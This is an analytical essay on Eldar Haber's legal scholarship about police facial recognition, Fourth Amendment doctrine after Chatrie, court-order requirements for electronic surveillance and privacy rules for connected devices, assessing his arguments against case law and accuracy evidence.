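# Eldar Haber on AI in policing, surveillance and criminal justice

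## Who Eldar Haber is and the US law his arguments rest on

Eldar Haber is a legal scholar who writes about how criminal and privacy law should treat new technology. The University of Haifa lists him as an associate professor in its law faculty and a co-director of the Haifa Center for Law & Technology. He did his doctorate at Tel Aviv University from 2011 to 2014. He then held posts at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society from 2015 to 2018 and was a visiting researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law from 2023 to 2025. He works in Israel, but most of his articles appear in American law reviews and deal with US federal law.

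He started with copyright, particularly the state's decision to treat infringement as a crime. The earliest article on his list, from 2011, concerns "three strikes" policies, under which repeat infringers can lose their internet access. In a 2014 article he asked whether copyright should cover works that are themselves illegal. Cambridge University Press published his book *Criminal Copyright* in 2018. By then he had moved towards surveillance and the internet's effect on criminal justice. He wrote about civil liberties online with Niva Elkin-Koren in 2016. In 2017 he wrote about the sealing of criminal records and, with Tal Zarsky, about protecting infrastructure from cyberattack.

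Haber then published several articles on smart toys, children's devices and always-on microphones in 2019 and 2020. In "Racial Recognition" (2021), he argued that police should stop using facial recognition until Congress sets rules. In 2023, he and Rotem Kadosh-Nussbaum published a Hebrew article on facial recognition in predictive policing, which uses data analysis to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. In 2025, the European Research Council gave him €2 million for RecodingJustice, a project on generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) in criminal justice systems.

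### How he argues

Most of this work follows the same pattern, and *The Wiretapping of Things* (Haber, 2019) is a good example. The article is about police access to connected devices, meaning everyday objects with sensors and an internet connection. It begins with the history of eavesdropping law and a description of the devices. Haber then applies the Constitution and the federal statutes to the devices, one provision at a time, looking for places where the legal categories don't fit. He finds several, concludes that the framework protects privacy badly, and proposes amendments to it. He discusses what judges might do with existing law, but he writes mainly for legislators and usually calls for new law.

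This kind of argument can establish quite a lot. It can show, for example, that a smart speaker's maker fits neither of a statute's two categories of company, or that two similar pieces of data get very different protection. Anyone can check these claims by reading the law.

Haber's statutory analysis can't establish how often the problems he identifies matter in practice. He collects little data of his own, and his evidence that police use connected devices comes largely from news reports of single cases, such as an Arkansas prosecutor's demand for recordings from a murder suspect's Amazon Echo. Such reports prove that the practice exists but not how common it is, and a legislator can't use them to judge whether a proposed rule would prevent more harm than it causes. His case for amending the statutes also depends on a value judgment. A reader could accept all of his statutory analysis and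 still reject the amendments because they care more than he does about catching offenders.

### The Fourth Amendment and the *Katz* test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. It allows a judge or magistrate to issue a warrant only on probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in the place searched. The warrant must specifically describe that place and the things sought. If police conduct is not a search or a seizure, the amendment doesn't apply, and the police need no warrant unless a statute requires one.

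For a long time the Supreme Court treated surveillance as a search only if it involved physical intrusion. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) it allowed federal agents to tap telephone wires without a warrant because nobody had entered the suspects' premises. *Katz v. United States* (1967) ended that approach. Agents had bugged a public telephone booth, and the Court held that this was a search. Courts later adopted the two-part test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion in the case. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable.

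The *Katz* test depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable." Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location data, complained that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect. Haber's applications of *Katz* have the same problem. For example, he suggests that a runner wearing a fitness tracker might not expect privacy in the distance of the run but would expect it in their vital signs. That sounds right, but he has no survey to support it, and a judge with different intuitions could decide otherwise.

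### The third-party doctrine after *Chatrie*

The biggest exception to *Katz* is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else. It rests on two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of his checks and deposits. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court extended this rule to the numbers a person dials on a home telephone. In both cases, it reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to a company.

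That rule was tolerable when companies held checks and dialed numbers, but it covered far more once they held people's messages, photographs and movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to apply it to cell-site records, which show the cell towers a phone has connected to. The majority reasoned that these records reveal far more than a bank slip, and that people don't really "share" them in the ordinary sense because carrying a phone is close to unavoidable. But the Court called its decision narrow. It ruled on seven days of data and left open whether the same protection covers shorter periods.

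*Chatrie* dealt with a shorter period. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 meters. Google first gave anonymous data on 19 users for one hour, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The data came from Location History, an optional service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to give Google the data.

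On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, pointed out that even a brief look can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that a wiretap is still a search even if it is short. On the third-party doctrine, she reasoned that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to some service, so opting in can't forfeit their privacy. Gorsuch agreed that a search had occurred, but on property grounds, reasoning that the location log was Chatrie's own "effect" even though Google stored it.

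Justice Samuel Alito objects in his dissent that card payment records can now be as intimate as a location log, and that cards are nearly as hard to live without as phones, yet *Miller* still leaves bank records unprotected. The majority does not really answer this objection. Kagan repeats *Carpenter*'s contrast between location data and bank records without addressing the point that bank records have changed.

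So the third-party doctrine survives, but it covers less than it did. As the law now stands:

- *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law. The Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant for bank records or dialed numbers.
- Obtaining a person's phone location records from a company is a search, however short the period. Police generally need a warrant, with an exception for emergencies.
- For purchase histories, web searches and payment-app logs, the answer is unclear. The holding is about location, but Kagan also wrote that people do not share private information merely by "doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Alito reads the older doctrine as still covering such records, and worries that it won't for long. Data from a smart speaker or a fitness tracker is in much the same position.

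Haber wrote in 2019 that technological and social change was making the doctrine obsolete. *Chatrie* moves the law considerably toward that view but does not adopt it.

The ruling may not help Chatrie himself. Courts can exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search, but there is an exception for officers who relied on a warrant in good faith, and the trial judge had admitted the evidence on that ground. The U.S. Supreme Court did not review that point. It also left the Fourth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each step. Since July 2025, Google has kept Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can therefore no longer answer this kind of warrant.

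### The ladder of court orders

The Constitution sets only a minimum. Congress regulated wiretapping in 1968, the year after *Katz*, and in 1986 passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which updated the wiretap rules and added the Stored Communications Act for data stored on a company's servers. Together with the Fourth Amendment, these statutes require police to show stronger justification for obtaining more revealing information.

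| Order | What police must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, usually with no judge's approval in advance | Basic account details: name, network addresses, means of payment |
| Section 2703(d) order | Specific facts giving a judge reasonable grounds to think the data relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Other records about an account, such as who wrote to whom and when |
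| Search warrant | Probable cause, and a particular description of what they will search and seize | The content of stored messages; phone location records |
| Super-warrant | Probable cause, plus the extra conditions of the Wiretap Act | The content of live communications |

(Section 2703(d) is a provision of the Stored Communications Act. There is also a side rung, the pen register order, for collecting non-content data such as dialed numbers in real time.)

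Suppose detectives suspect someone of selling drugs through an email account, and they know the address but not who owns it. They can subpoena the provider for the name on the account, the IP addresses used to log in, and perhaps a credit card number. To find out whom the suspect writes to, they need a section 2703(d) order from a judge. They must give the judge facts, such as a buyer's statement that he ordered through the account, but they don't yet need probable cause.

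The detectives should get a warrant to read the stored emails, although the statute does not always require one. Haber writes that the 1986 rules require a warrant for the content of messages that a communications provider has held for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for files with a remote storage service, the rules allow a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order. A federal appeals court undercut that scheme in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), holding that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails their provider stores. Haber describes this as the prevailing view, although the Supreme Court had not ruled on email directly. *Chatrie* supports it, since Kagan lists emails among the things a user reasonably regards as his own. The detectives' warrant application would therefore name the account, the offense and the period, and explain why the account probably contains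 evidence.

To listen to the suspect's phone calls as they happen, the detectives need a super-warrant, which Haber notes the law deliberately makes hard to get. A senior official must approve the application, and the crime must be on a statutory list of serious offenses, which includes drug dealing. The detectives must persuade the judge that ordinary methods, such as the informant and surveillance they have already tried, have failed or would not work. They must also identify the line they want to tap and show probable cause to believe the suspect commonly uses it. The order has a time limit, and while it runs they must minimize what they overhear, for example by not listening when he calls his mother about her health. The law entitles him to notice of the wiretap afterwards.

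### Equal protection

None of this deals with discrimination. Police can satisfy every rung of the ladder and still direct their searches mainly at one racial group, and a challenge on that ground usually belongs under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". (Courts apply the same principle to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment.)

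In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs challenging a rule that is neutral on its face must prove a discriminatory purpose as well as a discriminatory effect. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. had challenged a written test that they failed at about four times the rate of white applicants, and they lost. The Court reasoned in part that a standard based on effects alone would put in doubt a great many taxes, licensing rules and welfare programs that weigh more heavily on some racial groups than on others. Three years later, in a case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Court explained that purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, so going ahead despite a foreseeable harm doesn't count.

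Plaintiffs can prove discriminatory purpose indirectly, through officials' remarks, departures from normal procedure, or a pattern so stark that nothing else explains it. Statistics alone are seldom enough in criminal justice. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia relied on a study that found that, other things equal, defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence. The Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against him because he had not shown that anyone in his case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

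This test works poorly for software. If a police department buys a face-matching program that makes more errors on Black faces, and nobody there wanted that outcome, a plaintiff can have strong evidence of a discriminatory effect but no evidence of a discriminatory purpose. Even proof that the department knew about the error rates would probably not be enough to show purpose. However, Congress can prohibit unjustified disparities by statute regardless of intent, as it has done in employment law.

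## Haber's case for halting police facial recognition until Congress sets rules

In *Racial Recognition*, Haber (2021) asks Congress to temporarily ban government use of recognition technology, software that identifies people by their face, voice, way of walking or other bodily traits. Congress would lift this moratorium for police only after studying the technology and writing rules for it. Haber uses "racial recognition" to mean police use of this technology when there is racial bias in the software, the data or the officers.

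Haber mostly discusses the use of facial recognition to identify an unknown suspect. An officer submits a probe photo, perhaps a still from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a set of measurements and searches a database for similar ones. The law professor Andrew Ferguson writes in *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment* that a search may return as many as 20 to 50 faces, ranked by similarity, from which an analyst picks a suspect. Nearly all, and sometimes all, of the people on such a list are innocent. A match that identifies the wrong person is called a false positive.

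### Where bias enters

Haber first argues that most of the software's developers are white men, and that people tend to recognize faces of their own race more easily, which can unintentionally shape what the developers build. The software also learns to tell faces apart by training on photos, and if most of those photos show white men, it will work best on white men.

The databases that police search can also be racially skewed. Police build mugshot databases from arrests, and Black people make up a larger share of these databases than of the population, so they are more likely to come up in a search, rightly or wrongly. Databases scraped from the internet may instead underrepresent Black people, who Haber notes appear less often online. Clearview AI, for example, sells police the ability to search billions of images taken from social media and other sites.

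Police choices matter too. Departments decide where to put cameras and where officers with body cameras patrol, which affects whose faces end up in probe photos. Officers decide whom to search for and how to interpret the results. Even an unprejudiced officer may trust the software too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The point about developers is the weakest of these. Modern systems learn from photos, so a programmer's own ability to recognize faces matters mainly through the choice of photos and tests. Training data matters more, although according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, nobody yet knows which aspects of appearance account for the gaps between groups. The point about mugshots is simple arithmetic and would hold even with better software.

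### The evidence in 2021 and since

One of Haber's main pieces of evidence is a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, 11 of whom were people of color, a group that made up about 20% of Congress. It therefore wrongly matched roughly 10% of the members of color and 4% of the white members.

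The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) objects that the ACLU accepted matches at a confidence level of only 80%. The objection is fair, since a stricter setting would have produced fewer false matches. But the test also shows the effect of scale. The software made over 13 million comparisons with only about one false match per 480,000, which was still enough to link one in 19 members of Congress to a stranger's mugshot.

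Haber also cites a weekly Detroit police report showing that 97% of the department's facial recognition requests concerned Black people. Nearly 80% of Detroit's residents are Black, so the figure is less striking than it sounds. To show bias in the choice of targets, one would also need to know what witnesses reported and cameras recorded about the suspects.

His third example is the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit who spent 30 hours in custody. Haber dates the arrest to June 2020, but it took place in January and the press reported it in June. He adds that police misidentified another Black man a few days later. He apparently means Michael Oliver, but Detroit police arrested Oliver in July 2019.

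The software has improved a lot since then. The Federation of American Scientists reports that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations, and that modern systems err about once in 1,000 attempts under good conditions. The lawyer Stewart Baker argues in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022) that the racial disparities came largely from a couple of technical issues.

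But the gaps have not closed. According to Privacy SOS, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these systems, found in 2019 that false positives in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes later NIST tests in which the highest false positive rate for any group was often over 100 times the lowest. It also notes that the absolute differences were often below 1%. Even a small error rate, though, produces many false matches when police search millions of photos.

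These tests also differ from police work. The ACLU points out that a laboratory can't test the particular database a police force searches or reproduce the full range of poor images that officers submit. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that accuracy is much lower on surveillance images and harder to measure. So Baker may be right about the trend, but the error rate in actual investigations remains unknown.

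Meanwhile, the number of known wrongful arrests has risen. The ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, list fourteen, most of Black people. In their newest case, Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the thief's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the photos by eye, thought the two women looked similar, and didn't check where Williams had been. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail after a false match in Jacksonville, Florida, and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

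Fourteen is small next to the 2,878 arrests that New York police made with the technology's help in its first five years, but nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, listed in the AI Incident Database, found that police seldom disclose their use of facial recognition, so many people never learn that it led to their arrest.

The cases support Haber's view that human decisions matter as much as software. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. Haber reports the New York police's claim that they had made no false arrests through facial recognition, but in 2025 they arrested a man who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. These arrests look more like automation bias than deliberate racism.

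### Why equal accuracy would not be enough

Suppose a city has 100,000 residents in group A and 900,000 in group B. Police have arrested members of group A at a far higher rate, so their database holds 50,000 photos from each group. The software wrongly matches 1 photo in 10,000 in both groups, so each search produces 5 false matches from each. A resident of A therefore has a 1 in 20,000 risk of being falsely matched, nine times the 1 in 180,000 risk for a resident of B, even though the software is equally accurate for both groups.

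The city could equalize the risk by putting everyone in the database. The same software would then produce 10 false matches from A and 90 from B, or 1 in 10,000 for each group. But each search would turn up 100 innocent people instead of 10, and the police would have every resident's face on file. Haber's proposals raise the same dilemma, because he would forbid anyone to use datasets that statistically misrepresent groups. Read literally, that rules out many mugshot databases, and he doesn't say whether police should then search everyone's license photos or search nothing.

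Haber's second reason to doubt that accuracy is enough is that even perfect software would help a prejudiced officer find the people he wants to find. He cites reports in which correct matches caused the harm: police in Miami and New York used facial recognition to track down Black Lives Matter activists, and Baltimore police identified protesters by linking their pictures to social media profiles.

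### Why he does not rely on the Constitution

Haber finds little help in the First Amendment, which protects speech and association. Fear of identification may keep people away from a protest, but merely identifying someone doesn't violate their rights. People who say police arrested them in retaliation for their speech generally lose if the police had probable cause.

Under the Fourth Amendment, people have little claim to privacy in a face they show in public. Police can usually search their own mugshots, as well as state driver's license photos unless state law forbids it. Under the third-party doctrine, people also have little claim to privacy in many of the photos they gave to companies. Clearview is a harder case because it probably broke websites' terms of service to get its images, but Haber thinks that is a matter for contract law and similar rules. The Fourteenth Amendment requires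 proof of discriminatory purpose, which is hard to get even against a racist officer, because he will not admit his motive.

Most of this concerns whether police may run the search. The Fourth Amendment limits police more at the next step, arrest, which is a seizure and needs probable cause. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November that police may not arrest someone on an AI match alone. He let a suit proceed against a detective who had allegedly done so and, for now, denied the detective qualified immunity, a doctrine that often shields officials from damages and that Haber had named as an obstacle. This is an early ruling by one trial judge, but it suggests that courts can do more about wrongful arrests than Haber expected.

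### The three stages

Haber expects little from the courts, so he wants Congress to act. In the first stage of his proposal, Congress would ban all government use of recognition technology and stop funding it. Courts would not admit matches as evidence, even in cases already under way.

In the second stage, a single federal office would study whether the technology helps police and what harm it does. Congress could make an exception for identifying suspects only if the benefits proved greater than the harm.

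The third stage is a permanent set of rules. Software would need error rates that are low and equal across groups, and companies would have to follow NIST's standards, which are now voluntary. Police would have to notify the people they searched for and disclose the other candidates the software returned. They would need a warrant for every search, and companies would need a court order to run searches for them. Live tracking of people in public would stay illegal.

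Haber leaves the standard for the warrant open. Ferguson proposes a "probable cause-plus" test, which resembles the rules for wiretaps, only for tracking a particular person through video, and even there he would prefer a ban. Haber cites the test as if it covered recognition technology in general. For identifying a suspect from a still photo, Ferguson wants an ordinary probable cause warrant, limited to serious felonies.

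Requiring a warrant would limit how often police run searches and would create a record of each one, but it would do less to prevent wrongful arrests. Ferguson says police would often meet his standard easily, since they already have a crime and a photo of the suspect. The judge would approve the search before anyone knew whom the software would identify. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police made their mistake after the search, by failing to check the result.

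### A permanent ban, or ordinary police use

In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) call for a permanent ban. They argue that perfect accuracy might make matters worse, because officials would find the technology irresistible and use it more. People would then avoid protests or places of worship for fear of ending up on a watchlist. In The New York Times, they doubted that anything would ever justify lifting a ban.

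In the short term, Selinger and Hartzog want nearly the same thing as Haber. They supported a 2020 bill that would have banned federal use of facial recognition and withheld some federal money from states and cities without their own moratoria. They disagree with Haber about what comes next. He believes good rules can make identification safe enough, whereas they think the power to identify people is itself dangerous.

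The case for police use rests on results such as the New York arrests. In another example, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the FBI and a child-protection center identified or arrested 68 trafficking suspects in 2023. Haber accepts that the technology could help find missing children and trafficking victims. But arrest counts don't show how many suspects were guilty, or how many the police would have caught without facial recognition.

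The comparison with human witnesses gives supporters a better argument. A moratorium would send detectives back to lineups and sketches, and the software is often more accurate than people. Haber counts it against developers that people are worse at recognizing faces of other races, but this is surely a bigger problem for eyewitnesses. He never compares the two methods' error rates, which a legislator would need to know before banning one of them. Police often combine the two, though, which complicates the comparison. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups in which a witness picked a lookalike the software had found.

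### Can identification stay separate from surveillance?

Haber's plan depends on allowing identification while banning surveillance. The two use much the same software, and many identifications can add up to surveillance. The Baltimore police found out who had attended a protest without live tracking. Ferguson warns that if searches need no justification, police could automatically run a search on every face their body cameras record.

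A law could still set workable limits on identification by requiring a warrant for one photo of one suspect in one crime, and a log of every search. Haber suggests that judges consider how many times police have already searched for the same person. These limits can keep identification fairly narrow, but they depend on rules that would arrive only in his third stage.

Haber writes that democracies must never allow live tracking, but he later concedes it seems implausible that the US would refuse to use it to find terrorists during an attack, and he asks for rules on such cases. Once a city has built a live system for emergencies, however, the police have it every day, and only the rules keep them from using it at other times.

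### Does his belief in inevitability undercut the moratorium?

Haber asks Congress to halt facial recognition, a technology that police already use. Yet he also writes that stopping a technology after its deployment is "highly difficult, if not impossible," and that police use of AI is more or less inevitable.

Haber's call for a moratorium doesn't quite contradict his claim of inevitability, because he thinks a pause can slow adoption and give Congress time to write rules before the practice becomes normal. But he would lift the moratorium only if a study shows that the benefits outweigh the harms. If the study never shows this, the moratorium becomes the permanent ban he considers unrealistic, and he would have to give up either the condition or the claim of inevitability.

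The claim of inevitability is the weaker of the two. Yu and Wessler count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that ban police from using facial recognition at all, so governments evidently can prohibit it. It is less clear whether the bans work. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the police received a name from a bank investigator and may never have run a search themselves. A moratorium that covered only government searches would not have helped her. Haber partly recognizes this problem. He discusses PimEyes, a website that lets anyone search for a face, and admits that his rules might not stop officers from using it.

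### What the US and the EU had done by 2026

By 2026, Congress had passed neither a moratorium nor a general law on police facial recognition, but states and cities had set their own limits. POGO's *Key Facts About Face Recognition for Policymaking* describes a 2021 Maine law as the first to set strict statewide limits, including a probable cause rule. Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit by agreeing that officers would no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. Indiana has passed a similar rule.

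These last two measures directly address the most common failure without requiring a halt. They also do more than an unenforced department policy. The police department in the Kentucky case already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes how police in Jacksonville treated possible matches as probable cause.

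The EU chose regulation without a moratorium. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or other imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. This ban is close to Haber's position on live tracking, including the exceptions he found hard to refuse. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet.

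The Act regulates identification less strictly than Haber proposes. It requires a judge or another authority to approve searches of recorded images, but exempts the initial identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime, which is the search Haber wants to require a warrant for. The Act does forbid police from taking action with adverse legal effects based solely on the result of such a search. It set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

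### Predictive policing and police robots

Haber mentions predictive policing only briefly in *Racial Recognition*, noting research showing that police have used it disproportionately against communities they already policed heavily. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which software trained on past arrests sends officers back to the same neighborhoods, where they make more arrests, which add to the data that sent them there. The EU's AI Act bans predictions that a particular person will commit a crime if those predictions are based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it does not ban forecasts about places.

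Haber places both technologies in a history of American policing with five eras. Other scholars had described a Political Era from 1840 to 1920, a Professional Model Era up to 1970 and a Community Policing Era after that. Haber adds Digital Policing, which he dates from the arrival of the public internet in the early 1990s. He then forecasts a fifth era, Autonomous Policing, in which robots might partly or fully enforce the law, perhaps within our lifetimes. His main evidence is that some militaries have begun to automate, which is weak support for a forecast about police because they work under different laws. His case for a moratorium doesn't depend on this forecast.

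## Haber's case for new rules on connected devices, smart toys and critical infrastructure

Police facial recognition mostly relies on pictures taken in public or posted online. Connected devices also record what people do at home, and sometimes data about their bodies. In *The Wiretapping of Things*, Haber argues that US law protects this data poorly, both when police ask a company for stored data and when they want to switch on a device and listen live.

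The University of Haifa's Center for Cyber Law & Policy supported the article together with the Israel National Cyber Directorate, a security agency in the Prime Minister's Office. The government therefore helped pay for this work on surveillance law, though the article argues for tighter limits on the state.

Police were already using such data when Haber wrote. Investigators with a warrant compared a man's account of escaping a house fire with his pacemaker records, and he was later charged with arson and insurance fraud. In Wisconsin, Fitbit data helped clear a murder suspect. Haber also cites a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report that fewer than 10,000 households using one company's home-automation product could generate 150 million data points a day, or at least 15,000 per household. A single thermostat reading reveals little, but many readings from many devices can show when someone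 sleeps, goes out or has company.

### Why the Amazon Echo fits neither category

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as a phone company or email provider does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as Dropbox does. Haber applies these categories to the Amazon Echo, a speaker that waits for a wake word such as "Alexa", records what the user says next and sends it to Amazon's servers.

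The first category protects messages in "electronic storage", which means either temporary storage on the way to a recipient or a backup copy. Echo recordings are neither. Amazon may keep them indefinitely, partly to train its software.

The second category protects data that a company holds solely to provide storage or processing, and only if the company has no permission to look at the contents for other purposes. Amazon's privacy notice allowed it to use customers' information to personalize their shopping and improve its stores, so data from the Echo probably falls outside this category too.

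In the first half of this argument, Haber conflates whether a service lets people send messages with how the company stores them. An Echo can send an email or call another Echo, so Amazon probably provides a communication service for those uses. Haber partly accepts this, writing that the classification may depend on what the user was doing, since the same speaker can work like a search engine, an email program or an intercom. Recordings from a single evening could therefore fall under several different rules. His conclusion is strongest for questions and commands addressed to Alexa.

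If the Act doesn't apply, two protections remain. One is the Fourth Amendment, though even after *Chatrie* its application to data from a smart speaker is unclear. The other is the company's willingness to refuse, which depends partly on its privacy policy.

### The Bates case

In 2016, Arkansas investigators suspected James Bates of murdering a man who had died in Bates's hot tub. The home's smart water meter showed unusually heavy use, which they took as a sign that Bates had hosed blood off the patio. They also noticed an Echo in the house and asked Amazon for any recordings the device had made that night.

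Amazon gave investigators Bates's account information and purchase history but refused to hand over recordings. It argued that the demand was too broad and threatened its customers' privacy and First Amendment rights. Before a court ruled, Bates agreed to release the recordings. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge in 2017.

The case illustrates how much investigators' access to data depends on the company that holds it. Amazon chose which data to surrender and which to fight over, and a smaller firm with fewer lawyers might have surrendered everything. The case is a poor illustration of the gap in the Stored Communications Act, because Amazon was resisting a warrant rather than one of the weaker orders that worry Haber.

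### Listening live

Stored recordings usually contain only what someone said after the wake word. To hear a whole conversation, police would have to turn on the microphone, which would require a super-warrant. Haber thinks most of the conditions for a super-warrant are easy to apply to connected devices. For example, police can show probable cause for a speaker in the same way as for a telephone.

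The exception is the requirement to describe the nature and location of the equipment, or the place where police will intercept the communication. A smart refrigerator stays in the kitchen, but a fitness tracker goes wherever its owner does, and people can move an Echo from the living room to a bedroom or a friend's house. Haber argues that police would often need intrusive surveillance just to locate the device.

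This problem looks smaller than he suggests. By his own figures, telephones accounted for 92% of the wiretaps installed in 2017, and most of those were cellphones, so portability doesn't prevent a wiretap. The statute also allows a "roving" wiretap, which follows a person instead of a fixed line. To get one, police must identify the suspect and show probable cause to believe that the suspect's actions could thwart interception at any one facility. That rule suits someone who keeps changing phones better than someone who simply wears a watch.

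Haber expects device wiretaps to fall mainly under the rules for wire and electronic communications, because the separate rules for "oral" communications concern people talking face to face. But two people talking in a kitchen are face to face, even if a smart speaker picks up their words. A roving order for such conversations depends on whether it is impractical to specify the place in advance. So the law probably provides a way to authorize the eavesdropping that worries him most, and the more serious question is whether its requirements are strict enough.

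### What the 2003 car-microphone ruling decided

In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against an FBI attempt to listen to people in a car through the microphone of its built-in safety system. The Wiretap Act requires that interception cause only "a minimum of interference" with the service, and listening in would have completely disabled the safety features.

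The 2003 ruling did not forbid police to listen through a car's microphone. It left open how much interference would be acceptable, and a system that could transmit to the FBI and still call for help might have been allowed. Haber also cites a 2012 decision in which the same court indicated that police could activate a cellphone's microphone if they specifically requested that power and the order clearly granted it. The 2003 ruling would therefore do little to protect the owner of a smart speaker that kept answering questions while police listened.

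### Why device makers need not build in wiretaps

Police with a valid super-warrant may still be unable to carry it out. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police can tap them, and the Federal Communications Commission extended this duty to internet phone calls in 2005. The duty does not generally cover makers of speakers, watches or toys, because they are not "telecommunications carriers" (roughly, companies that carry other people's communications for hire or replace much of the local phone service). A court can order a company to help with a wiretap, as the FBI's car case shows, but that does not create a duty to build the capability in advance.

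Haber thinks it would work badly if Congress extended the duty to every device maker. Phone networks were centralized and fairly uniform, but connected devices communicate in many different ways, and some may be unable to transmit live. Compliance costs could also keep small companies out of the market.

His strongest objection is that nobody has a reliable way to keep criminals and foreign governments from using a backdoor that a company builds for the police. With end-to-end encryption, where only the users hold the keys, someone would also have to store spare keys for the government and make sure that each one opened only the communications covered by a warrant.

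Police could instead hack the device through a flaw it already has. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help it open a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the request when someone else offered a way in. Haber suggests that hacking may be better for security because it creates no new weakness, though he worries about misuse and weak judicial oversight. Police who want to keep using a flaw also have a reason not to tell the manufacturer, which leaves everyone else who owns the device exposed, but Haber gives this problem less attention.

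### The "ultra-warrant" and other reforms

Haber's main proposal is that police should need an "ultra-warrant", granted only in rare cases, for live access to connected devices. He argues that practical difficulties limited older surveillance, so the law didn't have to. To plant a bug, officers had to enter a building and hide it, and only seven of the 2,421 wiretap orders carried out in 2017 were for oral communications. That difficulty disappears if a company can turn on a microphone that the suspect has already bought and installed.

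A judge considering an ultra-warrant would look at which sensors the device has and how sensitive their data is. Haber would also add several conditions:

- Police would stop listening when a conversation was irrelevant, as they must with phones. Courts would not admit incriminating evidence about people outside the investigation.
- There would be a time limit on keeping the recordings, and police could keep only incriminating material about people under investigation.
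- If a wiretap might weaken security for other users, the agency would have to prove that this one would not.
- Policymakers would check whether live access actually helps solve crimes, and abandon it if it doesn't.
- People could review the access afterwards and challenge requests that were too broad. Judges would be slower to forbid companies from telling users about them.

Haber's rule on outsiders would exclude some evidence of serious crimes. If police listening to a drug dealer through his speaker heard his brother confess to an unrelated murder, prosecutors could ask a judge under current law for permission to use the confession. Under Haber's rule, they could not use it at all. He is trying to protect relatives and guests who never chose to live with a microphone, but he doesn't say whether he would make an exception for the gravest crimes.

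The security condition may also be stricter than it looks. Almost any built-in police access weakens security for everyone who uses the product, so agencies could seldom meet the condition except by hacking a single device.

Haber proposes that police should have to meet the wiretap standard to get stored data from a device that records all the time, because they could collect the recordings a few minutes later and learn nearly as much as from a live wiretap. He concedes that most voice assistants don't yet record all the time. The rule would matter more for fitness trackers, which collect data continuously.

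### Kerr's defense of the third-party doctrine

Haber also wants courts to narrow the third-party doctrine. He argues that, at the very least, they must not apply it to devices that are not always-on. If police secretly activate a microphone, they obtain words that the owner never shared with the manufacturer, so the owner has not disclosed them to a third party. He adds that even always-on devices deserve some protection, especially when continuous collection is essential to how they work.

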